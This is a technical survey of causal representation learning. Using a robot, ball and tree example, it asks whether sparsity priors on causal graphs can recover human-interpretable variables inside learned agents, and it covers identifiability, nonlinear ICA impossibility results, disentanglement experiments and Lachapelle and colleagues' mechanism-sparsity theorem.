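# Can sparsity priors on causal structure recover human concepts inside learned agents?

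## The question and the causal terms it rests on

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as video, the variables that generated the data and the cause-and-effect relations among them. It joins research on causality with deep learning, two fields that developed separately. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most work on causality starts from variables that are already named, such as altitude and temperature, and asks which influences which. Deep learning starts from pixels or text, and a neural network forms whatever internal variables help with its task. Those variables need not match anything a person would name. The question is whether assuming that each variable directly influences only a few others is enough to make them match human concepts, and whether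 this works for agents, which are systems that learn to choose actions.

### A robot, a ball and a tree

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a camera pointed at a robot, a ball and a tree. An agent steers the robot's wheels and receives only the camera images and the record of its own commands. Nobody labels the objects, although the theory assumes that the learner knows how many variables to look for.

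Each image depends on three numbers, the horizontal positions of the tree, the robot and the ball. These are the latent variables, quantities that help generate the observations but are hidden from the agent. The mixing function is the unknown function that turns them into an image, here the optics of the scene and the camera. In symbols, $x^t = f(z^t) + n^t$, where $x^t$ is the image at time $t$, $z^t$ is the list of three positions, $f$ is the mixing function and $n^t$ is random noise.

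The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In this scene every arrow runs from one moment to a later one, because Lachapelle and colleagues assume that no latent variable acts on another instantaneously. Each object's position depends on its previous position, and nothing else moves the tree. The robot's position also depends on the steering command and on the tree, which stops it in a collision. The ball's position also depends on the robot, which can push it, and on the tree, which it can bounce off. That makes seven of twelve possible arrows, and it matters which five are missing. The robot and the ball never move the tree, the ball never moves the robot, and the steering command doesn't act directly on the tree or the ball.

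A mechanism is the rule that sets a variable's value from its direct causes, plus noise. Schölkopf and colleagues write it as $X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ is the set of variables with arrows into $X_i$ and $U_i$ is the noise. For example, the robot's mechanism determines the robot's next position from its last position, the tree's position and the steering command. Each mechanism defines the conditional probability of a variable given its direct causes, and the product of these conditional probabilities is the joint distribution of all the variables.

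An intervention is an outside change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the others as they were. Bolting the ball to the ground is a hard intervention because it fixes the ball's position whatever the robot does. Changing the ball's weight or the robot's torque is a soft intervention because the affected variable still responds to its causes, but by a different rule. Interventions distinguish a causal model from a merely predictive one. If the robot spends most of the footage next to the ball, the ball's position is a good predictor of the robot's, but carrying the ball away will not move the robot.

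Pixels would make poor variables for a graph of this kind. Moran and Aragam (*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, 2026) point out that intervening on a single pixel is generally not meaningful. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Two positions change, but many pixels change with them. If the camera or the lighting moves instead, every pixel may change at once.

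### Why anyone wants the variables in human terms

Agents can perform well without such variables. Dreamer, an agent that plans with imagined sequences of future events, compresses its sensory stream into an internal state. Kori and Russo (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that this state need not have any explicit causal or human meaning. An agent of this type might push the ball competently using two internal variables, each a different mix of the robot's position and the ball's.

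Suppose an engineer wants to know why a robot swerved. If one coordinate represents the tree and another represents the ball, the engineer can change the first, hold the second fixed and see whether the robot still swerves. If the coordinates blend the two objects, changing one coordinate changes both objects at once. Lachapelle and colleagues mention interpreting the causes of an agent's actions as a possible use of their method, but they did not test this on agents.

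Another motive is prediction in unfamiliar settings. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that a statistical model holds only while conditions stay the same, whereas a causal model is made of modules, and an agent in a new environment may need to adapt only a few of them. If the robot gets new tyres, its mechanism needs relearning, but the tree's does not. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) contrasts this with a non-causal factorisation of the same data, where the whole model needs fine-tuning.

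People also want to change one thing in an agent without disturbing the rest. How cleanly the variables must be separated depends on the kind of change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that editing a single piece of knowledge requires a separate coordinate for each variable. To steer behaviour towards a concept, they suggest, it may be enough to isolate the group of coordinates that belong to it, even if they stay mixed within the group.

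### Two readings of "inside learned agents"

One way to get human variables inside an agent is to train it with the sparsity assumption from the start. Its world model, the part that predicts how the surroundings change after an action, then has a sparse causal graph. Moran and Aragam describe this as building interpretable models "from the ground up".

The other way is to use the prior to analyze an agent that was trained without it. Joshi and colleagues describe how this would work for language models. The network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs, replace the camera images, and the analyst looks for a map from activations to coordinates with causal meaning. This approach can be applied to networks that already exist. However, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a general weakness of after-the-fact methods is that they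 rely on auxiliary approximations and not on the model's native computation. Another difficulty is that sparsity in the scene is a property of the world, where trees, for example, do not chase balls. A network trained to push the ball may encode that world with dense internal dependencies, in which case the sparsity assumption is false of its activations.

Fitting a causal graph to an agent's behaviour is different from either. *CausalXRL* (2026) ran trained agents for 200 episodes in simulated environments, including LunarLander and CartPole, and fitted causal models to the recorded transitions. The variables were the environments' own state features, so there were no latent variables to recover. The paper presents the graphs as readable surrogates for the agent's behaviour and explicitly makes no claim to recover its internal reasoning or neural computations.

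### Three things called sparse

The word "sparse" covers three assumptions in this literature, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Mechanism sparsity is the assumption that the causal graph has few arrows, counting those from actions and past states. A learner can apply it by penalizing the total weight of the arrows in its estimated graph, as in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), or by capping the expected number of arrows, as Lachapelle and colleagues do.

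The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is about change between environments, where each environment is a setting with one fixed set of mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues state that small changes in the distribution of the data should usually not affect all the mechanisms at once. Swapping the ball for a heavier one changes only the ball's mechanism, while covering the ground with ice changes both the ball's and the robot's. The graph has seven arrows in both cases, so the number of changed mechanisms can differ even when the number of arrows stays the same. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) uses the hypothesis to find the arrows among variables that are already given, and proves that if the hypothesis holds, the paper's score identifies the entire graph with high probability.

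Activation sparsity is the assumption that few features are active on any one input. It underlies sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Their usual training objective, in the notation of Joshi and colleagues, is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a - \psi(\phi(a)) \rVert^2\big] + \lambda \lVert \phi(a) \rVert_1,$$

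where $a$ is the activation vector, $\phi$ turns it into features, $\psi$ turns the features back into activations and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many features. No arrow appears anywhere in this formula. The scene shows how far apart the two ideas are. The robot is always somewhere, so its position is "on" in every frame, and the three positions can have a sparse graph without ever being sparsely active. A feature such as "the robot is touching the ball" is off most of the time, whatever the graph looks like.

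### From a theory of consciousness to a research programme

The idea that sparsity might lead a network to human concepts goes back to the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) starts from the observation that a conscious thought combines only a few concepts. The proposed agent has a very large internal state, from which an attention mechanism selects a few elements at a time. Training favours internal states in which these small sets of elements form true or useful statements about the world. Bengio gave the example of a pile of blocks, where it is easy to predict whether the pile will fall off the table but hard to predict where each block will land. An agent that predicts abstract variables therefore has an easier task than one that predicts pixels. Bengio also advised starting with experiments that involve no language. If familiar concepts emerged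 there, they could be attributed to the training objective alone.

The 2017 text speaks only of predictions that involve few dimensions. A mathematical form came with the revision that Bengio posted in December 2019, which describes the joint distribution of high-level concepts as a sparse factor graph:

$$P(S) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_j f_j(S_j).$$

Each factor $f_j$ expresses a dependency among a small set of variables $S_j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A variable may take part in many factors, and factors have no direction, so this assumption is related to, but different from, the assumption of few causal arrows. Bengio's evidence was natural language. A sentence links a few words and usually makes a strong claim about them, so a learner with this prior should tend to discover the variables that people talk about. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*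 (2020), which Bengio wrote with Anirudh Goyal, also claims that the distributions language can conveniently describe should have sparse factor graphs. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2016) offers some independent support from cognitive science. It notes that many cognitively natural structures, such as trees, rings and grids, are very sparse graphs, though these arrange entities and do not describe causes.

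All of this evidence suggests that human concepts have sparse relations, which makes sparse models a reasonable place to look for human concepts. But the hope for readable agents requires the converse, that variables with sparse relations will be human concepts, and the evidence does not show that.

In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues recast the question in causal terms, naming the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations as a central problem for AI. They proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis as one way to make progress. They cautioned that full recovery of the causal structure "may often be unreasonable", and that the variables a learner can extract, and how finely they are divided, depend on the interventions and other signals available to it. Lachapelle and colleagues, who credit Bengio's hypothesis as an early inspiration, then proved that under stated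 conditions a sparse graph can suffice to recover the latent variables. They published these results first in 2022 and at greater length in 2026.

Bengio has since returned to the idea in a safety proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), with Bengio as lead author, describes a "Scientist AI" that explains its observations with sparse causal models, which consist of many small mechanisms, each with as few variables as possible. The paper treats human understanding of why the system reaches its decisions as a core safety requirement.

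### The argument in five premises

The idea that a sparsity prior will expose human concepts inside an agent combines five claims. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

1. The world has variables of the assumed kind. There must be a fact of the matter about which latent variables generated the images. Lachapelle and colleagues assume a true mixing function, without which their definition of successful recovery would have no content, and they also assume that each latent variable carries interpretable information. Their theory further requires different positions to produce different images. That fails as soon as the ball rolls behind the tree.

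2. The prior singles those variables out. Observation alone does not, because a model that tracks the robot's position and the sum of the robot's and the ball's can reproduce every image as well as one that tracks the two positions separately. The prior has to exclude such blends, and the sparsity theorems state conditions under which it does.

3. People recognise the variables. Joshi and colleagues remark that CRL generally takes human-interpretable latent variables for granted, whereas the study of a real network may turn up structure for which people have no word. A coordinate could then be unique and causally important, and an engineer would still not know what to call it.

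4. A learner can find them in feasible time. The theorems describe a model that fits unlimited data perfectly. To get there in practice, Lachapelle and colleagues explain, one needs sufficiently flexible networks, a sufficiently large dataset and an optimiser that finds the global optimum. The scene allows $2^{12}$, or 4,096, possible graphs; ten objects and one steering command allow $2^{110}$. A large search space does not prove that the search is hard, but it does rule out trying every graph.

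5. The agent's own computation uses them. An analyst may be able to read the ball's position off the activations of a controller that in fact steers by the tree alone. Joshi and colleagues warn against sliding from the first kind of finding to a claim of the second kind. In a pilot study they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models, and roughly half admitted a stronger reading than the evidence supported, which they put down to unsettled terminology and not to unreliable findings. Training with the prior from the start helps only if the agent's decisions actually run through the recovered variables. The design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pairs its readable causal theories with a separate neural network that answers questions, and the paper expects that network's quick answers to remain generally uninterpretable. An agent with the same division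 of labour could have a clear map of the tree, the robot and the ball and still choose its route by a computation that nobody can follow.

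## Identifiability and why observation alone does not fix the variables

Whether a prior can single out the intended latent variables is a question about identifiability. In the strict sense, a model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data:

$$P_{\theta_1}(x) = P_{\theta_2}(x)\ \text{for all } x \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti illustrate the definition with a coin in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). If the only parameter is the chance of heads, unlimited tosses determine it, so the model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads whenever the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with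 a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no amount of data can distinguish the two.

Strict equality is too much to ask of latent variables. Nothing in a video of the robot, the ball and the tree shows which position should come first in the list, or whether to measure it in metres or feet. Researchers therefore prove identifiability up to a stated equivalence relation, written $\sim$:

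$$\theta \sim_{\text{obs}} \hat\theta \implies \theta \sim \hat\theta.$$

The left side means that the true model $\theta$ and the learned model $\hat\theta$ are observationally equivalent. In the robot scene, both models give every video the same probability under every sequence of steering commands. The relation on the right specifies how the two models may still differ, so a theorem is stronger when this relation allows fewer differences.

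### Four grades of recovery

Lachapelle and colleagues compare two models using the map $v = f^{-1} \circ \hat f$. The learned mixing function $\hat f$ maps the learned coordinates to an image, and $f^{-1}$ maps that image to the true variables. Each grade of recovery is a restriction on $v$.

| Grade | What $v$ may be | What the learner has in the robot scene |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth remixing | Any smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse | Three numbers that together fix the scene, each possibly a curved blend of all three positions |
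| Linear remixing | An invertible matrix, sometimes plus a constant | Three weighted sums of the positions |
| Block recovery | A separate invertible map for each group of variables | The tree's position in one coordinate, with the robot and the ball mixed in the other two |
| Component-wise recovery | A reordering, plus an invertible relabelling of each coordinate | One coordinate per object, perhaps on a stretched or reversed scale |

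A perfect fit guarantees only smooth remixing. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that any two observationally equivalent models differ by such a remixing, which also maps one model's dynamics onto the other's. The two middle grades, linear remixing and block recovery, overlap, but neither implies the other. Linear remixing can blend all three objects but excludes curved blends, while block recovery permits curved blends within a group but keeps the tree out of them. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that proofs typically establish linear remixing first, then use independence or sparsity to reach component-wise recovery.

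### A rotation that no data can detect

Leave out the tree and the passage of time, and let $r$ and $b$ be the positions of the robot and the ball, each measured from its average. Suppose that across images they are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

$$u = \frac{r+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad w = \frac{b-r}{\sqrt2}.$$

An image with $r=2$ and $b=1$ has $u \approx 2.12$ and $w \approx -0.71$. The variances of $u$ and $w$ are both $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Their covariance is half the variance of $b$ minus half the variance of $r$, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the pair $(u,w)$ has the same distribution as $(r,b)$.

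A second model can therefore use $u$ and $w$ as its latent variables. Its mixing function first computes $r = (u-w)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (u+w)/\sqrt2$ and then renders the picture as before. Each image has the same probability under both models. But in the second model, raising $u$ by 1 while holding $w$ fixed moves the robot and the ball by about 0.71 each, and changing $w$ alone also moves both, so neither $u$ nor $w$ gives the position of a single object.

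Any other angle would work as well. Unequal variances don't remove the ambiguity, because a model can rescale the coordinates before it rotates them. Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains many measurements using a few hidden Gaussian factors.

### The impossibility theorems

If the mixing is linear, this problem arises only with Gaussian variables. Suppose $r$ and $b$ are instead spread uniformly over a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, and $u$ and $w$ become dependent, because when $u$ is at its largest, $w$ must be zero. Independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals, uses this dependence. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a learner can look for the least Gaussian combinations. With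 linear mixing and at most one Gaussian variable, this recovers the original variables up to order and scale.

Nonlinear mixing destroys the guarantee. The reason is a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. For two observed quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$g(\xi_1,\xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1).$$

This is the percentile of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$. Percentiles are uniformly distributed whatever the value of $x_1$, so $g$ is independent of $x_1$. In the scene, the first coordinate can be the sum of the two positions, and the second can be the percentile of the robot's position among images with the same sum. These coordinates are independent and together determine the image, but each mixes the two positions. (In the Gaussian example, the percentile depends only on $r-b$, which gives the 45-degree rotation again.) The first coordinate could be almost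 any other smooth function of the positions, and a matching second coordinate would still exist.

In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions unless the mixing functions are restricted, and they constructed families of these solutions. Their 1999 journal article is the usual reference for this result. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure, and adds that they also proposed an identifiable version with a strongly restricted nonlinearity in the article.

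Deep-learning researchers were training networks to find disentangled representations from unlabelled images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They showed that for two or more independent latent variables with density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one, almost everywhere.

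The proof hides a rotation inside two changes of scale:

1. Replace each variable by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian variable.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, such as the 45-degree rotation.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1.

Suppose the positions are already uniform between 0 and 1, with the robot at 0.9 and the ball at 0.5. Step 2 gives 1.28 and 0, the rotation gives 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.18. Across all images, the new pair is again uniform and independent. With linear mixing, the diamond would have revealed the blend, but a flexible mixing function can compensate for the changes of scale. A method that uses only images cannot distinguish the two models, so its representation is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

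The theorem covers only independent latent variables, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. It also does not rule out that real data have structure a learner could exploit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that exploiting this structure requires two kinds of assumptions. Assumptions about the model lead the learner to a specific set of solutions, and assumptions about the data make those solutions match the process that generated the data. A sparsity penalty provides only the first kind, and the second must be true of the process itself.

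### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments on six methods of the time, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Each variant adds its own term to the training objective to encourage disentanglement. They trained every variant at six strengths of this term on seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored each model against the known factors behind the images, such as an object's shape and position.

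The penalties generally did make the coordinates that the networks sampled during training less correlated, but the disentanglement scores depended heavily on the random seed, which sets arbitrary details of a training run such as the network's starting weights. On average, method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed. Runs with a poor penalty strength often outscored runs with a good one because they had a luckier seed.

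The study found no way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free measures showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen using labels did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and disentanglement score stayed the same. That fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score changed too. Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples.

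These results fit the theorem but don't test it directly. The theorem compares models that fit unlimited data perfectly, whereas the results come from finite training runs on simple images, all with one network architecture and ten latent coordinates. The study does show that encouraging independence was not enough to make these methods dependable, even on data sets where the factors were obvious to any human observer.

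### A rotation that redraws the causal graph

The choice of latent variables also affects which causal arrows a model contains. Komanduri and colleagues give a small example with two zero-mean Gaussian variables and linear mixing. In one model $z_2$ causes $z_1$, and in the other there is no arrow at all. With suitable mixing matrices, both produce observations with the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 29 & -27 \\ -27 & 26 \end{pmatrix},$$

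which fixes the whole distribution of such data. The second model has simply taken the first model's two noise terms as its variables, with their order swapped and their signs flipped.

Lachapelle and colleagues construct a similar case in which the learner also sees time and actions. The latent variables follow

$$z^t = W z^{t-1} + a^{t-1} e_1 + \text{noise},$$

where $W$ is a symmetric matrix, the action $a$ pushes only the first variable, and every variable receives independent Gaussian noise of equal size. Any symmetric matrix can be written as $W = UDU^\top$, where $U$ is orthogonal and $D$ is diagonal. Using $U$ to rotate the latent variables gives a second model with the same observations, in which no variable affects any other.

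Suppose, for example, that a spring joins the robot to the ball, so that each pulls equally on the other, and that the steering command moves only the robot:

$$r^t = 0.6\,r^{t-1} + 0.3\,b^{t-1} + a^{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad b^t = 0.3\,r^{t-1} + 0.6\,b^{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

The 45-degree rotation turns these equations into

$$u^t = 0.9\,u^{t-1} + 0.71\,a^{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad w^t = 0.3\,w^{t-1} - 0.71\,a^{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

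The true model has five arrows, four among the positions and one from the steering command. The rotated model has four, because it loses the two arrows between the objects and gains a second arrow from the command. Both models satisfy the assumption that no latent variable acts on another instantaneously, and both fit every video equally well. If the positions were observed directly, that assumption and a standard condition called faithfulness would determine the graph. The ambiguity arises only because the learner has to choose the variables as well as the graph.

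The example shows that a sparsity prior can favour variables that are not human concepts. Between these two models, a learner that minimised the total number of arrows would choose the blends, while one that counted only the arrows from the command would choose the robot and the ball. So whether a sparsity prior recovers human concepts depends on the true graph and on which arrows the prior counts.

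### What can break the tie

The learner cannot rule out the rotation in the first example because one fixed distribution gives it too few constraints. Suppose there is a second recording, made on a day when the robot roamed more widely, so that the variance of $r$ is 4 while that of $b$ is still 1. The covariance of $u$ and $w$ is then $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$. The true coordinates are independent on both days, but the blends are correlated on the second, so a learner that knows which images come from which day can reject the blends. If both variances had risen to 4, the learner could not have detected the rotation, so the second recording helps only because the two variances changed by different amounts.

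The label "which day" is an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity that changes the distribution of the latent variables. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem in 2020, together with a network called the identifiable variational autoencoder. They assumed that the latent variables are independent once the auxiliary variable $y$ is known, and that each follows an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian:

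$$p(z \mid y) = \prod_i \frac{h_i(z_i)}{C_i(y)}\; e^{\,\lambda_i(y)\,\cdot\,T_i(z_i)}.$$

$T_i$ is a fixed list of summaries of a variable, which for a Gaussian are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. The weights in $\lambda_i(y)$ change with the auxiliary variable, and the dot means multiplying each summary by its weight and adding the results. The base function $h_i$ is fixed, and $C_i(y)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the weights vary enough across values of $y$, the model is identifiable even with a general nonlinear mixing function. Hyvärinen and colleagues call these the strongest results so far among those that rely on distributions changing between known segments of data. They add that recovery can be incomplete. In the simplest models, the learner recovers only the square of each component, so it would learn the robot's distance from the centre but not which side the robot is on.

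Other kinds of extra information also impose conditions that a blend is likely to fail:

- Time helps if each latent variable evolves independently of the others, because the true coordinates are then independent at every time lag as well as within each frame. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for discrete-time and continuous-time signals* proves recovery up to order and monotone rescaling for sufficiently smooth, invertible mixing, provided the signals have enough temporal structure.
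- Several views of a scene help if only some variables differ between them, because the coordinates of the unchanged variables should stay the same.
- Restrictions on the mixing function remove the flexibility that hides a blend. Linear mixing is one such restriction, and another is to require that the latent variables change the image in mutually perpendicular directions.
- Sparsity helps if blending adds connections, either between latent variables and pixels or in the causal graph.
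- Interventions help because a change to one object's mechanism can look like a change to several mechanisms in a model with blended variables.

Each of these methods works only if its assumption is true of the variables one wants to recover. The robot and the ball are connected by a spring, so they do not evolve independently. With the steering off, the blends $u$ and $w$ evolve independently and persist at different rates, 0.9 and 0.3. A method that relied on independent evolution would therefore recover $u$ and $w$ instead of the robot and the ball.

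### Prediction, finite data and meaning

Good prediction is not evidence that a model has the right variables. The two models of the spring give identical probabilities to every video, so no amount of held-out footage could distinguish them. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* divides a training objective into a task, which determines what information the representation must keep, and a constraint, which determines how the representation is organised. Predictive accuracy measures only how well the model performs the task.

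Identifiability is also a property of a model, not of the algorithm that fits it. The guarantee holds only if the true process belongs to the assumed class, and it does not specify how much data a learner needs. In the two-day example, the blends have a correlation of −0.6 on the second day, which a dozen or so independent images would be enough to detect. If the robot's variance had risen only from 1 to 1.1, the rotation would still be ruled out in theory, but the correlation would be about −0.05. Detecting that would take nearly 1,800 images, even for a learner that could measure $u$ and $w$ directly.

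Identifiability also doesn't ensure that the recovered variables are the ones people would choose. For the spring, an engineer who repairs robots would want $r$ and $b$, while a physicist might well prefer $u$ and $w$, which, for objects of equal mass, describe the pair's overall movement and the spring's stretching.

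## How a sparse causal graph pins down hidden variables

The spring example shows that counting arrows can favour blends over real objects. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) proved that, under stated conditions, counting arrows favours the true variables. The theorem covered only exponential families and only causal graphs that meet a particular criterion. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) extended it to arbitrary graphs and worked out which variables stay mixed when the criterion fails. The 2026 paper by Lachapelle and colleagues also removes the restriction to exponential families.

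### The model

The theory keeps the observation model $x^t = f(z^t) + n^t$ with Gaussian noise. The mixing function $f$ can be any smooth function that has a smooth inverse on the set of images it produces. All the sparsity is in the dynamics, which have the form

$$p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}) = \prod_i p\big(z_i^t \mid \text{past values of its parents},\ \text{actions that target it}\big).$$

The product means that the hidden variables at each step are conditionally independent given the past. Once the past positions and commands are known, learning the robot's next position doesn't help predict the ball's. The mechanisms can use the whole history, so the model can handle velocity even though a single image doesn't show it.

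Two tables of zeros and ones record the arrows. In $G^a$, the entry in row $i$ and column $\ell$ is 1 if action $\ell$ directly affects variable $i$. In $G^z$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if past values of variable $j$ directly affect variable $i$.

### From a perfect fit to one equation

Suppose a learned model fits the data perfectly. The map $v$ turns its coordinates into the true variables, and component-wise recovery means that each true variable depends on only one learned coordinate. Lachapelle and colleagues derive a constraint on $v$ in four steps:

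1. The two models give every video the same probability, so their dynamics must match after a change of variables: $\hat p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}) = p(v(z^t) \mid v(z^{<t}), a^{<t})\,|\det Dv(z^t)|$. Here $Dv$ is the Jacobian of $v$, the matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the rate at which true variable $i$ changes with learned coordinate $j$.
2. Taking logarithms turns the product on the right into a sum.
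3. Differentiating with respect to the learned coordinates brings out a factor of $Dv$, by the chain rule.
4. Differentiating again with respect to the actions removes the determinant term, because the determinant does not depend on the actions.

The result is

$$\hat H = Dv^\top H, \qquad H_{i\ell} = \frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial z_i^t\, \partial a_\ell}.$$

$H$ is a matrix of action effects. If each variable is Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, then $H_{i\ell}$ is the rate at which action $\ell$ shifts the expected value of variable $i$, divided by $\sigma^2$. $\hat H$ is the corresponding matrix for the learned model.

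Because the variables are conditionally independent, the logarithm of the dynamics is a sum with one term per variable, and only the robot's term contains the robot's new position. If no arrow runs from an action to the robot, that term doesn't contain the action, so no term contains both and the second derivative is zero. Every missing arrow therefore gives a zero in $H$ for the true graph and in $\hat H$ for the learned graph.

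A penalty on learned arrows forces zeros into $\hat H$. If $Dv$ had many non-zero entries, it would usually spread each action's effect over several learned coordinates and fill in those zeros, so the penalty pushes $Dv$ towards few non-zero entries. If an entry of $Dv$ is zero everywhere, the true variable does not depend on that learned coordinate. The argument can fail because effects can also cancel, which would leave zeros in $\hat H$ even when $Dv$ has many non-zero entries.

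### Counting arrows

Take the robot and the ball without the spring, and give each object its own action:

$$r^t = r^{t-1} + a_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad b^t = b^{t-1} + a_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, so the rotation to $u = (r+b)/\sqrt2$ and $w = (b-r)/\sqrt2$ again gives a model that fits equally well. In both models each coordinate depends on its own past and nothing else, so only the action arrows differ. For the true positions, $H$ is the identity matrix divided by $\sigma^2$. For the blends,

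$$\hat H = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The true positions need two action arrows and the blends need four. A learner that minimises arrows chooses the robot and the ball.

Now change only the controls. The first action pushes both objects to the right, and the second pushes them apart:

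$$r^t = r^{t-1} + a_1 - a_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad b^t = b^{t-1} + a_1 + a_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The same calculation gives

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The true positions now need four arrows, but the blends need only two because the first action moves only the sum and the second moves only the difference. The same learner therefore recovers the blends, and better training would not change this. If we treat $u$ and $w$ as the true variables, each action has a single target and the theorem below applies, so every sparsest model that fits the data recovers the sum and the difference.

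The sparsity prior also fails to recover the robot and the ball when their noise is unequal. Suppose the robot's noise has variance 2 and the ball's has variance 1. The sum and difference then have correlated noise, which violates the model's assumptions. But $r+b$ and $r-2b$ have independent noise and need only three arrows, fewer than the four that $r$ and $b$ need.

The sum and difference count as human concepts only in some cases. People describe a two-fingered gripper by where the hand is and how wide it is open, which are the average and the difference of the finger positions, but few would describe a robot and a ball that way. In these examples, minimizing the arrow count recovers whatever the actions control separately, so it recovers the objects only if the actions control them separately.

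### Sufficient influence

In the second example, the effects of $a_1$ on the two objects cancel in the difference $w$ because $a_1$ always moves the objects in the same proportion. The theorem excludes such cancellation with an assumption called sufficient influence. It requires that, for almost every value of the latent variables and for each action $\ell$, the columns $H_{\cdot\ell}$ produced by different past states and action values together span every direction available to the variables that the action targets. An action with one target therefore only needs a non-zero effect, while an action with two targets must affect them in different proportions on different occasions.

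Suppose $a_1$ shifts the robot by $a_1$ and the ball by $a_1^2$. Its column is proportional to $(1, 2a_1)$, which is $(1,0)$ when $a_1 = 0$ and $(1,2)$ when $a_1 = 1$. These two vectors span the plane, so no single blend is unaffected by the action in both cases. Lachapelle and colleagues give a similar example with three variables. They note that if the squares are replaced with linear effects, the assumption fails for any action with more than one target.

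A similar condition applies to on/off actions, with differences in place of derivatives. If nothing depends on the past, a switch that affects two variables at once gives only one difference vector, which cannot span two dimensions. If the dynamics make the switch's effect depend on the current state, different states can give different vectors that together span both dimensions. A group of interventions known to share the same targets can also provide enough vectors, even if the targets are unknown.

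With this assumption the proof is short:

1. Because the columns for an action span all the allowed directions, $Dv^\top$ must map each of those directions into the set of learned coordinates that the action targets in the learned graph.
2. Any invertible matrix can be reordered so that its diagonal has no zeros. After reordering the learned coordinates in this way, the learned graph must contain every arrow of the true graph.
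3. The sparsity condition requires the learned graph to have no more arrows than the true one, so the two graphs are identical up to that reordering.
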